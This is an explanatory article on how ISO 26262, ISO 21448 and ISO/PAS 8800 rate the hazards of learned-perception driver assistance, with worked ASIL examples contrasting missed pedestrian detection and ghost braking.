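# Hazard analysis and risk assessment for driver-assistance functions with learned perception: severity, controllability and ghost braking

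## Driver assistance, learned perception and how hazards are rated

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the early design step in which engineers list the ways a vehicle function could endanger people and rate the risk of each. Carmakers follow the procedure in ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The ratings determine how strictly a company must develop the function.

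Engineers originally developed the procedure for faults in parts, such as a shorted wire or a processor that computes a wrong value. Many driver-assistance functions now depend on learned perception, which is software trained on example images to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians. This software can miss a pedestrian, or report one who is not there, even when every part works as built. A car with automatic braking may then fail to brake for a person, or brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

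### What the functions do and who drives

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. It stays inactive for nearly all of a trip and then acts for a second or two. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) works continuously, holding a speed the driver sets and slowing the car to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. Some versions also stop the car in a queue and start it again. Supervised steering-plus-speed assistance, such as traffic jam assist, combines ACC with steering that keeps the car in its lane.

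SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these functions into levels of automation from 0 to 5. AEB is Level 0 because it never takes over part of the driving for a sustained period. ACC alone is Level 1, and steering and speed control together make Level 2. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) applied the ISO 26262 analysis to nine systems at these levels on a 40-foot city bus. They explain that at Levels 1 and 2 the human supervises the system and monitors the surroundings. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task while engaged.

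The driver is therefore responsible with all three functions, but how much the driver is doing differs. A driver whose car has only AEB is already steering and working the pedals when the system brakes, while one using Level 2 assistance may have done nothing but watch for the past twenty minutes.

### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry street. A pedestrian steps off the kerb and stops in the lane 25 metres ahead. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, and production systems differ in their sensors and settings.)

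A radar at the front of the car sends out radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the shift in frequency gives the closing speed. Software links the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and speed. The track contains little information about what the object is. A steel plate in the road can return a stronger echo than a pedestrian.

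A camera captures new images many times a second and supplies much of the information the radar lacks. A learned detector, typically a neural network, converts each image into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights on a large set of labelled images until its boxes match the labels well enough, without writing a description of a pedestrian. The scores come from the same training, and someone has to compare them with outcomes to find out whether 80% of boxes scored 0.8 are in fact correct.

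Braking is a yes-or-no decision, so the developers set a confidence threshold. The software keeps the boxes that score above it and discards the rest. This can produce a false positive, which is a report of an object that does not exist, or a false negative, which is a failure to report an object that does. Suppose the pedestrian, half in shade, scores 0.62, while a patch of shadow on the asphalt scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both, and a threshold of 0.7 discards both. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only the pedestrian, but in another image a shadow may score higher than a person. With a given detector, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or more information.

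A second and third sensor can provide that information. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system and illustrates it with a vote among a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser range sensor). The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so a single sensor's mistake causes neither a miss nor a needless stop. In the worked example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters, and the estimated failure probability of the vote is about 1.1 in 100,000. That figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar at once, so the true figure could be much higher.

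Developers can also make the software wait until an object has appeared in several images in a row. At 30 images a second, waiting for three more images takes a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.4 metres.

Once the software has matched the camera's box to the radar track and placed the object in the car's path, it computes the time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if both parties keep their present speed and course. For a stationary pedestrian, this is distance divided by speed, here 25 metres / 13.9 metres per second, or 1.8 seconds. Full braking at 9 metres per second squared stops the car in v²/2a, or 10.7 metres. To stop short of the pedestrian, the car must reach full braking by the time the TTC has fallen to v/2a, or 0.77 seconds. That leaves about one second in which the driver may still brake or steer, or the pedestrian may walk out of the car's path.

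AEB functions commonly use that interval in stages. The generic AEB that Becker and colleagues analysed has three TTC thresholds. Its commands include pre-charging the brakes so that they respond sooner, cutting the drive torque, and raising or lowering the brake torque. The right command also depends on whether the vehicle is above the function's minimum speed and whether the driver is already pressing the brake or the accelerator.

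An early trigger leaves more room to stop, but it requires the system to predict further ahead. Becker and colleagues interviewed experts from suppliers, bus manufacturers and transit agencies, several of whom pointed to the long stopping distance of a bus. That distance could require the system to detect objects earlier, which could lead to more false positives.

A detector error does not always make the car act wrongly. If the detector loses a pedestrian in one image and finds her again in the next, the car may still brake in time. For hazard analysis, a missed detection is therefore a failure of the whole function to recognise a real collision threat in time. A false activation is a warning or braking when no collision threatens, and ghost braking (also called phantom braking) is a false activation that slows the car. Ghost braking can happen even with perfect detection. For example, a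 bus approaching a stop drives toward waiting pedestrians many times a day, and even when the function detects them correctly, it also has to recognise that it should not brake for them.

### From the function's definition to a safety goal

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but it has indirect legal weight. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of Germany, where a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect if it could not have avoided or recognised the defect given the state of technology. He writes that experts look to ISO 26262 for the state of technology in functional safety.

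The analysis begins with the item definition, where the item is the function under study. Engineers describe its intended behaviour, its limits and its interfaces with the rest of the vehicle, but leave the technology open. Becker and colleagues point out that the definition may include sensors that supply data about the surroundings without specifying whether they are cameras or radars. An emergency brake that runs on hand-written radar rules can therefore be described in the same words as one that runs on a neural network, which is one reason the scheme works less well for learned components.

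Next the engineers break the item into functions and use guide words to derive malfunctions from each one. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024), which uses AEB as a test case for automating the work, lists "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". For the function "request braking when an object is in the path", "no" means the car fails to brake, "unintended" means it brakes without cause, and "late" and "less" lead to a collision at reduced speed. Not every guide word fits every function; "more", for example, doesn't apply to a signal that is only on or off.

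Becker and colleagues added a second method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts take each command a controller can issue and look for contexts where issuing or withholding it would be unsafe. For AEB they found 8 commands, 60 unsafe ways of handling them and 81 scenarios that could cause these.

A malfunction leads to a hazard when it changes the behaviour of the whole vehicle in a way that could hurt someone. Many malfunctions lead to the same hazard. For example, a failed sensor and a lost message to the brake controller both cause "loss of vehicle deceleration". All nine bus systems together produced only 18 hazards.

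The danger of a hazard depends on the situation in which it occurs. Unwanted acceleration is less dangerous on an empty straight road than at a crossing full of pedestrians. Engineers therefore combine each hazard with operational situations, which they build from categories such as speed, traffic, road type and weather. A hazard together with a situation in which it can hurt someone is a hazardous event. Analysts can understate the rating, even unintentionally, by defining a situation so narrowly that it becomes rare, such as a wet bend at night in fog beside a school. ISO 26262 requires situations broad enough to prevent this.

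Each hazardous event then receives three ratings. Severity is the extent of the harm in the worst-case outcome. Exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in the situation. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle, to avert the harm by reacting in time. Engineers estimate controllability by judgement or from tests with drivers. The classes are as follows.

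| Class number | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0: no injuries | E0: incredible | C0: controllable in general |
| 1 | S1: light and moderate injuries | E1: very low probability | C1: simply controllable |
| 2 | S2: severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | E2: low probability | C2: normally controllable |
| 3 | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | E3: medium probability | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
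| 4 | none | E4: high probability | none |

On the controllability scale, a high number means that people have little control. Exposure concerns only the situation. The ratings exclude the likelihood of the fault because the analysis assumes that it has happened. The resulting grade determines how much effort must go into preventing the fault.

That grade is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. ISO 26262 gives it in a lookup table, but Schildbach describes a shortcut that adds the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any of the three, gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough. The shortcut reproduces all 36 cells of the table that Abbaspour and colleagues print. Half of those cells are QM, and only one, S3 with E4 and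 C3, is ASIL D. Between QM and D, changing any rating by one class moves the grade by one level, as when assessors disagree over whether drivers can control an event "normally" or only "with difficulty".

For hardware, the ASIL limits the rate of dangerous random failures. Schildbach gives the limit as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C. Software does not wear out or fail at random, so for software a higher ASIL means a stricter development process.

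Finally, the engineers write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement to prevent or mitigate the hazardous event. The goal takes the ASIL of that event, or the highest ASIL if it covers several events. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it also takes account of a safe state and how quickly the item must reach that state after a fault. For driver assistance, the safe state is often to have the function off and a warning given, because a driver is there to continue driving.

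### A first rating: brake lights that stay dark

The procedure is easiest to apply to a simple electronic fault. In this example, the item is the brake-light system, whose function is to light the lamps when the driver brakes. Applying the guide word "no" to that function gives the malfunction, in which a transistor fails and the lamps stay dark. At vehicle level, the hazard is slowing down without a signal to the traffic behind. The situation is moving traffic on a main road with another car following.

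If the brake lights fail, the worst likely outcome is a rear-end collision with severe injuries that people will probably survive (S2). Drivers brake with someone behind them on almost every trip (E4). Most following drivers will notice the shrinking gap and brake, though some will notice too late (C2). The classes sum to 8, which gives ASIL B. This is one defensible reading of the three classes, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) also gives brake-light outages as an example of ASIL B. The safety goal would be that the lamps light whenever the driver brakes. A circuit that measures the lamp current and warns the driver when it is missing could support this goal.

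The drivers behind the faulty car, rather than its own driver, have to control this event. An analyst who doubts that they can would choose C3, which raises the rating to ASIL C, while one with more confidence in them would choose C1, which lowers it to ASIL A. By comparison, Lohn lists an airbag that fires without a crash under ASIL D. Only one combination of severity, exposure and controllability gives ASIL D, so the rating implies a possibly fatal outcome in an everyday situation that hardly anyone could control.

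Outsiders can seldom check such judgements for real cars. When Becker and colleagues wanted to compare their bus ratings with those of passenger cars, they found that most carmakers keep their ASILs private for competitive and liability reasons. They used J2980 instead, an SAE International guideline that gives typical ASIL ranges for steering, propulsion and braking.

### Faults, insufficiencies and AI: the three standards

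The broken transistor falls under ISO 26262 because it is a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the HARA, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of a system. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may involve no malfunction in this sense, because the camera and chip can work correctly while the network gives the output that its weights determine.

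ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that gap. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the specification or of the system's performance that cause danger without any fault. The low sun in the example is a triggering condition, the circumstance that turns such a limit into dangerous behaviour. The scope ISO gives for the next edition expressly includes emergency intervention systems, automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver.

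Werling and colleagues use lane keeping to show how developers can apply the two standards to different failures while a human supervises. Extreme steering torque would overpower a driver even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing it is an ASIL D task. A simple limiter on the steering force does this without any perception software. The car can still steer gently out of its lane, but the driver can probably correct this, so Werling and colleagues rate it C1 and expect it to fall to QM. Developers then follow ISO 21448 and show in road tests that such failures are rare enough, for instance one in 1,000 hours. The same approach can be used for an automatic brake by capping its braking authority, which is the largest deceleration and speed reduction it may command.

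Under the adding rule, however, a C1 rating leads to QM only if severity and exposure add up to 5 or less. A potentially fatal outcome (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) still gives a total of 8 with C1, which is ASIL B. The driver's presence therefore spares the perception software strict requirements only when severity and exposure are low enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements, chiefly trained models. It sets out properties that a developer can use to argue that such an element is safe, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Werling and colleagues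 observe that the focus of safety work shifts from program code to data and tools.

As of early December 2026, the editions in force are ISO 26262:2018 (second edition), ISO 21448:2022 (first edition) and ISO/PAS 8800:2024 (first edition). ISO is revising all three. Two drafts for the next ISO 26262 went to ballot on 14 October 2026: *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware. The successor to ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI, for revision in February 2026.

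## Missed detection and ghost braking as two hazards

Missed detections and ghost braking can come from the same detector, but hazard analysis lists them separately because they endanger different people and different people can prevent the harm. A missed detection mainly endangers the pedestrian, and the driver can still brake. Ghost braking mainly endangers the people in the car and in the car behind, and avoiding a collision depends largely on the driver behind.

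### Where each hazard begins and ends

Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the function had done nothing. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), which tests an emergency brake in simulation, counts a false positive when the car brakes in a trial that would have ended without a collision anyway. It counts a miss only if an ideal brake could have avoided the collision. When other road users crossed the car's path, the brake acted in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and missed about 24%. It braked in 1.1% of the trials that needed no braking.

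Nobody can rerun an event on a real road. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car brakes, and she jumps back, as she would have done even if the car hadn't braked. The simulation's rule counts this as a false positive. For hazard analysis, however, it is not a false activation, because a collision was threatening when the car braked.

Late braking belongs with missed detection if the car brakes late because it recognised the threat late. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h had to reach full braking at least 10.7 metres before the pedestrian to stop in time. If it reaches full braking a fifth of a second later, 8 metres from her, it hits her at about 25 km/h. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, put braking too late and not braking at all in one category, since both lead to a collision. The difference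 matters for severity, because an impact at 25 km/h is much less likely to kill than one at 50 km/h. Analysts can list the two as separate hazardous events under the same hazard.

A detector may lose an object and find it again, which falls between late detection and missed detection. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle with a detector that runs ten times a second. Whenever the detector loses the vehicle, the car stops braking and must brake harder afterwards to compensate. In this example, five lost frames, or half a second without braking in total, are enough to cause a crash, even if the frames are not consecutive.

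A driver-assistance function can miss a person even when its detector has recognised her correctly. In the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, ISO gives the example of software that recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then discards the result because she moves too fast for one. A collision can also occur without a missed detection, when the car recognises the threat in time but still fails to stop. For example, *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the emergency brake of a driverless test robot and lists heavy rain as a cause of collisions because a wet road lengthens the stopping distance.

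Braking for a real object of the wrong class is harder to classify. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. The paper uses "braking for ghosts" for cases where an animal or a traffic cone is on a collision course and the learned component classifies it as a pedestrian. It leaves out radar noise. For hazard analysis, the danger an object poses matters more than the label the network gives it. Braking for a moose in the car's path may save the people in the car, even if the network labels it "pedestrian". Hitting a traffic cone does little damage, and braking hard for it could cause a worse collision from behind. Developers therefore have to specify which objects justify emergency braking, and braking for anything else is ghost braking.

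ISO's 2019 document also contains clearer cases. In one, an AEB system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a car ahead. In another, a vision system mistakes a picture of a running child, painted on the road to alert drivers, for a real child. The sign and the paint exist, but the car is not going to collide with either.

A false warning without braking is a false activation but not ghost braking. It causes harm only if the driver reacts badly, for instance by braking hard. Analysts can rate it as a separate hazard, usually with better controllability than ghost braking.

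Mild unwanted slowing under adaptive cruise control is ghost braking, but it is far less dangerous than an emergency stop. Suppose a second car follows 14 metres behind at 50 km/h, a headway of one second, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car ahead slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres before the follower brakes. At 9 metres per second squared, it shrinks by 10 metres. Werling and colleagues make this distinction in their safety requirement against false reactions, which forbids unnecessary braking "above comfort level". *Vision Zero* (2019) uses the same reasoning to propose a brake that builds up its force gradually. A false activation would neither jolt the driver nor surprise the driver behind, so developers could tune the brake to miss fewer hazards.

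### The hazard analysis of SMIRK

Carmakers rarely publish their ratings, so SMIRK is a useful case. Its radar reports any object with a time to collision below four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a further check rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes the check, the car brakes at full force.

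Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, in a workshop with every organisation behind the project. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, with a high risk of death, and its controllability as high, because the driver can brake. They rated the severity of ghost braking as high, because it can be fatal, and its controllability as very low, because the driver could not counteract it.

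Borg and colleagues assigned no S or C classes and did not rate exposure. RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes the code, places compliance with ISO 26262 outside the project's scope. The classes below therefore only illustrate how the wording could translate.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E3: a pedestrian crosses ahead | E4: another car follows |
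| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 7 | 10 |
| Grade | ASIL A | ASIL D |

Analysts could rate these hazards differently. An analyst who thinks ghost braking usually causes survivable injuries would choose S2, which gives ASIL C. One who doubts that drivers can compensate when the system misses a pedestrian would choose C2 or C3, which gives ASIL B or C. ASIL D for ghost braking is strict but defensible. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives some types of unintended braking as examples of ASIL C and certain types of unwanted deceleration as examples of ASIL D.

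SMIRK's developers designed it for a rural road with a speed limit of 70 km/h and no surrounding traffic, so no car can be following when it brakes for a ghost. Oddly, the fatal outcome they had in mind in their analysis probably lies outside those conditions. The analysis can legitimately include it, because hazard identification in ISO 21448 is explicitly not limited to the conditions for which a function is designed, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

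### Why the deadlier hazard can get the lower grade

Failing to detect a pedestrian is rated ASIL A and ghost braking ASIL D. This may seem wrong, because a car that hits a pedestrian at speed is more likely to kill someone than a car that brakes for no reason.

The severity scale ends at S3, so once analysts accept that a missed pedestrian and ghost braking can both kill, they give both hazards that class, even if one kills far more often. Most of the difference in ASIL then comes from controllability. If both hazards were rated E3 for exposure, the missed pedestrian would still get ASIL A and ghost braking ASIL C.

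The ASIL also does not rank hazards by their outcome alone, because it takes account of what people can still do once the failure has happened. After a missed detection, the driver has a working brake pedal and a view of the road. After a second of needless full braking, the car has already lost about 30 km/h, and nothing the driver does can give the car behind its gap back. (Field evidence on how often following drivers cope is a separate matter, and it bears directly on the C3 rating.)

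The lower grade for the missed pedestrian therefore depends on the driver being able to brake in time. In SMIRK's four-second window, a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres. Full braking takes 21 metres, so the driver has almost three seconds to start braking. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 1.5 seconds ahead of the car, the driver has only about 0.4 seconds, which is less than most people need to react. That event should be rated C3, which raises the grade to ASIL C.

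Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assumed C3 for every hazard on the driverless robot they studied, because nobody can step in. In the published part of their analysis, they rate a collision S2 and false braking S1. Without a driver, a missed obstacle is no longer easier to control than false braking, so controllability no longer offsets its higher severity.

### Whether a missed detection is a hazard at all

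Some would object that a missed pedestrian should not have a rating in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

1. A hazard is a danger that the function itself creates.
2. An emergency brake that misses a pedestrian leaves the car as it would be without the function.
3. That car would have hit the pedestrian too, because the driver was not braking.
4. The miss therefore creates no danger and only fails to remove one.

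When engineers apply the standards, they count a function's failure to prevent danger as a hazard, as well as any danger the function creates. Under ISO 26262, brake lights that fail to come on are a hazard, even though a car built without brake lights would be no safer. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lets analysts drop a behaviour only if each hazard it leads to is either harmless or controllable in general, and a missed pedestrian is neither. ISO 21448 also includes an example that limits collisions per distance due to late or missed detection.

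A defender could reply that other drivers rely on brake lights, whereas no pedestrian steps into the road because a car has AEB. The distinction is fair, but comparing a new car with one that lacks AEB is becoming artificial, because the European Union has required AEB on newly registered cars since July 2024.

When a pure emergency brake misses an object, the car behaves as it would without the function, because the brake does nothing until the last moment. This is not true of adaptive cruise control and Level 2 assistance. If cruise control fails to recognise a stopped car and holds its speed, the function itself is driving the car toward the collision. Werling and colleagues treat such cases separately from short emergencies, and give the example of a system that follows a truck and brakes too little or even accelerates.

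The claim that the driver would have hit the pedestrian anyway assumes that people drive the same way with the function as without it. ISO's 2019 document lists overconfidence in a system as a source of misuse. If drivers look away more often because they trust the function to brake, some of the collisions that follow a missed detection would not have happened in a car without the function. How much drivers do this has to be measured.

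This claim is also in tension with the C1 rating. If the driver can easily avert the collision, a car without AEB would usually not have hit the pedestrian, so an analyst can't apply both the claim and the rating to the same encounter. The C1 rating makes sense only as an average over many encounters, in most of which the driver brakes in time. The argument against rating the hazard concerns the few in which the driver does not.

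The argument still bears on how many misses are acceptable. Developers often use a positive risk balance, which requires that a system reduce risk overall. An emergency brake that misses a quarter of avoidable collisions and prevents the rest could easily meet this requirement, provided it seldom brakes unnecessarily and drivers do not become careless. That is a good reason to tolerate some misses, but the analysis should still include them, because otherwise a brake that never acts would have no hazards.

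A milder position is to accept the hazard but rate it QM because the driver remains responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) did this for hands-off driving, a Level 2 function that might switch itself on where it should not. They still rated the event S2 and C2 under ISO 21448 and concluded that it needed further risk assessment. They call it a common mistake to believe that QM components are irrelevant to safety.

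### Whether false braking is only an annoyance

Vaicenavicius and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2020 analysis, treating needless braking as a nuisance and not a danger. They wanted to show that developers can prove a car safe by testing its parts separately. In their example, a car drives at constant speed along a one-way, single-lane road and must stop for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is the number of objects multiplied by the probability of failing to stop for one. If the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km and fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000, the expected number is less than one collision per 100,000 km.

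This calculation does not include false braking. Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that it may make the car "functionally useless, but never unsafe". That conclusion assumes that the only harm that counts is hitting an object ahead, that nobody is driving behind, and that braking does not hurt the people inside.

If a safety target counts only frontal collisions, a detector that reports an obstacle in every frame meets it perfectly, because the car always stops, even though it can never drive anywhere. The calculation can therefore show that a car avoids obstacles, but not that it is safe in traffic.

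For simplicity, the example leaves out following cars, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge near the end of the paper. On real roads, they write, an unnecessary stop can injure the occupants and cause a collision with a following vehicle. To account for these risks, they propose estimating how often the conditions that provoke false braking occur and how often the car then brakes. Developers would also have to model the distance to other vehicles, how those vehicles brake, and the harm at different impact speeds. This takes much more data than the original example, most of it about other people's driving.

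Unintended braking can also injure the vehicle's own occupants. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 lists both falling occupants and rear-end collisions as hazards of unintended AEB braking. A belted driver may only be startled, but a standing bus passenger can be thrown to the floor even when no other vehicle is nearby.

ISO 21448 adopted the method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues for late or missed detections, but it also covers false braking. Its example limits the likelihood of unintended AEB braking to that of rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is cautious in one respect, since not every false activation ends in a collision. But it is also lenient, because an AEB cannot prevent all the rear-end collisions that the limit is based on.

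Regulators and developers also treat false braking as more than a nuisance. The rule on automatic braking from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has a separate requirement on false activation. According to *Vision Zero*, developers tune AEB for an extremely small rate of false positives and accept more misses in return, because an abrupt stop is dangerous when someone is following. Gentle false braking on an empty road is only an annoyance, but it is a hazard when the function can brake at full force in traffic.

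## Severity and exposure

Borg and colleagues called both of SMIRK's hazards potentially fatal without tying that judgement to impact speeds. Crash data can show at what speeds the judgement holds, because they link how violent an impact was to the injuries it caused. Exposure is harder to check because it depends heavily on how analysts describe the situation.

### The injury scale behind S0 to S3

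The usual measure of injury severity is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which scores each injury by its threat to life. AIS 1 is minor, such as a bruise or most cases of whiplash. AIS 2 is moderate, AIS 3 serious and AIS 4 severe. At AIS 5 survival is uncertain, and AIS 6 is almost always fatal. A person's overall score is that of their worst injury, called the maximum AIS (MAIS).

An annex to ISO 26262 links this scale to the severity classes through probabilities. An event takes the highest class whose condition it meets.

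| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| S0 | At most a 10% chance of any injury |
| S1 | More than a 10% chance of an injury of AIS 1 or higher |
| S2 | More than a 10% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | More than a 10% chance of an injury of AIS 5 or higher |

According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the annex is informative and leaves companies much discretion, for example to use MAIS or another injury score.

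The 10% threshold prevents rare outcomes from determining the severity class. Analysts first choose the worst crash that the situation could plausibly produce, and then assess how badly people are usually hurt in such a crash. A single death after a bump at walking pace would not make every such bump S3. The threshold also makes S3 very broad, because a type of crash that critically injures 11% of the people involved gets the same class as one that critically injures 90%.

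### A pedestrian struck at different speeds

An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury at each impact speed. Researchers fit it to crashes with known impact speeds and injuries. Brian Tefft did this for pedestrians, using US crashes from the 1990s, in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. He counted injuries of AIS 4 or higher, and all deaths, as severe.

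| Average risk | Impact speed for severe injury or death | Impact speed for death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 25% | 37 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 50% | 50 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 75% | 63 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 90% | 74 km/h | 93 km/h |

At 26 km/h the risk of an AIS 4 injury is 10%, so the risk of an AIS 3 injury must be higher and the event is at least S2. S3 begins at a somewhat higher speed, because critical injuries are rarer than severe ones. A reasonable estimate is 37 km/h, the speed at which 10% of pedestrians die.

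A car that fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her at 50 km/h therefore causes an S3 event. If it brakes late and hits her at 25 km/h, S2 is the better rating. Age also has a large effect, which is not visible in the averages. In Tefft's data, a 70-year-old struck at 40 km/h faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck at 56 km/h, so an analyst could defend S3 at a lower speed if the route passes a retirement home.

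*Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females* also shows a benefit from late braking. In its simulations, based on three European accident databases, an active safety system lowered the injury risk even in the crashes it failed to avoid, by changing the impact.

### Speed change and the people inside a car

For people inside a car, impact speed is a poor measure on its own. A car that hits a solid wall at 50 km/h loses all 50 km/h at once. If it hits a parked car of the same mass and the two move on together, it loses only 25 km/h, and the parked car gains 25 km/h. Engineers therefore use the change in velocity during the crash, called delta-V. If the vehicles do not bounce apart, the delta-V of vehicle A is

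delta-V of A = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

The lighter vehicle always undergoes the larger change in velocity (delta-V). If a 12-tonne truck runs into the back of a 1.5-tonne car, the car's delta-V is 89% of the closing speed and the truck's is 11%.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives severity bands for front-to-rear crashes, taken from a statistical injury model. The bands apply to belted front-seat occupants of the striking car.

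| Class | Delta-V |
|---|---|
| S0 | up to 19 km/h |
| S1 | 19 to 28 km/h |
| S2 | 28 to 37 km/h |
| S3 | above 37 km/h |

To be cautious, Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the whole impact speed as delta-V, though they note that the true figure is about half that when the two cars weigh the same. Their convention puts the start of S3 at a closing speed of 37 km/h, rather than the 74 km/h that follows from equal masses.

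The frontal bands can also be used for ghost braking, where the car behind hits the braking car. If the two cars have equal mass, the people in both undergo the same delta-V, but in the front car the seats push them forward and the head restraints catch their heads. Serious injuries are less common in rear impacts than in frontal ones, and whiplash is the typical complaint, so the frontal bands are a cautious upper limit for the people in the front car.

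If a car with SMIRK brakes to a standstill for a ghost and an equally heavy car hits it from behind at the road's limit of 70 km/h, each car has a delta-V of 35 km/h, which is rated S2. Under this reading, the grade for ghost braking falls from ASIL D to ASIL C. A potentially fatal rating would require, for example, a heavier vehicle behind, a following vehicle above the speed limit, a second collision, or the cautious convention.

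Pedestrian collisions and ghost braking reach S3 at very different speeds. A pedestrian is in mortal danger when hit at about 37 km/h or more, while belted people in cars of similar mass can usually survive a collision at twice that closing speed. The two hazards receive the same severity class only when analysts assume extreme circumstances for ghost braking.

### How long a missed detection lasts

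When a detector misses a vehicle, the impact speed depends on how long the failure lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model a car with automatic speed control that approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h. The car should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop five metres short of the vehicle. Whenever the function wrongly interrupts the braking, the car accelerates back toward its set speed.

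In this model, interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash, because the car compensates by braking harder, at up to 8 metres per second squared. The crash can reach S1 from 2.29 seconds, S2 from 2.76 seconds, and S3, which could be fatal, from 3.57 seconds.

These bounds are for the worst possible timing. In one run, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 22 km/h, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment is enough to cause the same impact. Rating by total duration is therefore conservative. It is also more useful to developers than a single class for "missed vehicle", because it shows which lapses need the strictest prevention.

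### Motorcyclists behind and standing passengers

Severity covers everyone the event could hurt, so the class for ghost braking depends on who is behind the vehicle and who is in it. If a car of equal mass hits it from behind at a closing speed of 40 km/h, each car has a delta-V of 20 km/h, which is S1. With the 12-tonne truck behind instead, the front car's delta-V is 36 km/h, which is S2.

A motorcyclist fares much worse. Motorcycle and rider together weigh perhaps 250 kg, so the car hardly moves and the people inside feel little. The motorcycle stops almost instantly, and the rider is thrown into the back of the car at nearly the full 40 km/h. Becker and colleagues, in their bus study for the Federal Transit Administration, count motorcyclists with pedestrians and cyclists as vulnerable road users, because nothing around them absorbs the energy of a collision. A helmet helps, but the pedestrian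 curve is still a better guide than the bands for belted occupants, and by that curve the event is S3.

The higher severity does not have to raise the ASIL, because lower exposure can offset it. A car is behind on almost every trip (E4), so with S1 and little chance of control (C3), the class numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. A motorcycle close behind is much less common. If analysts rate it S3, E2 and C3, the sum is again 8. If they think it common enough for E3, as it would be in Rome or Hanoi, the sum is 9 and the grade rises to ASIL C.

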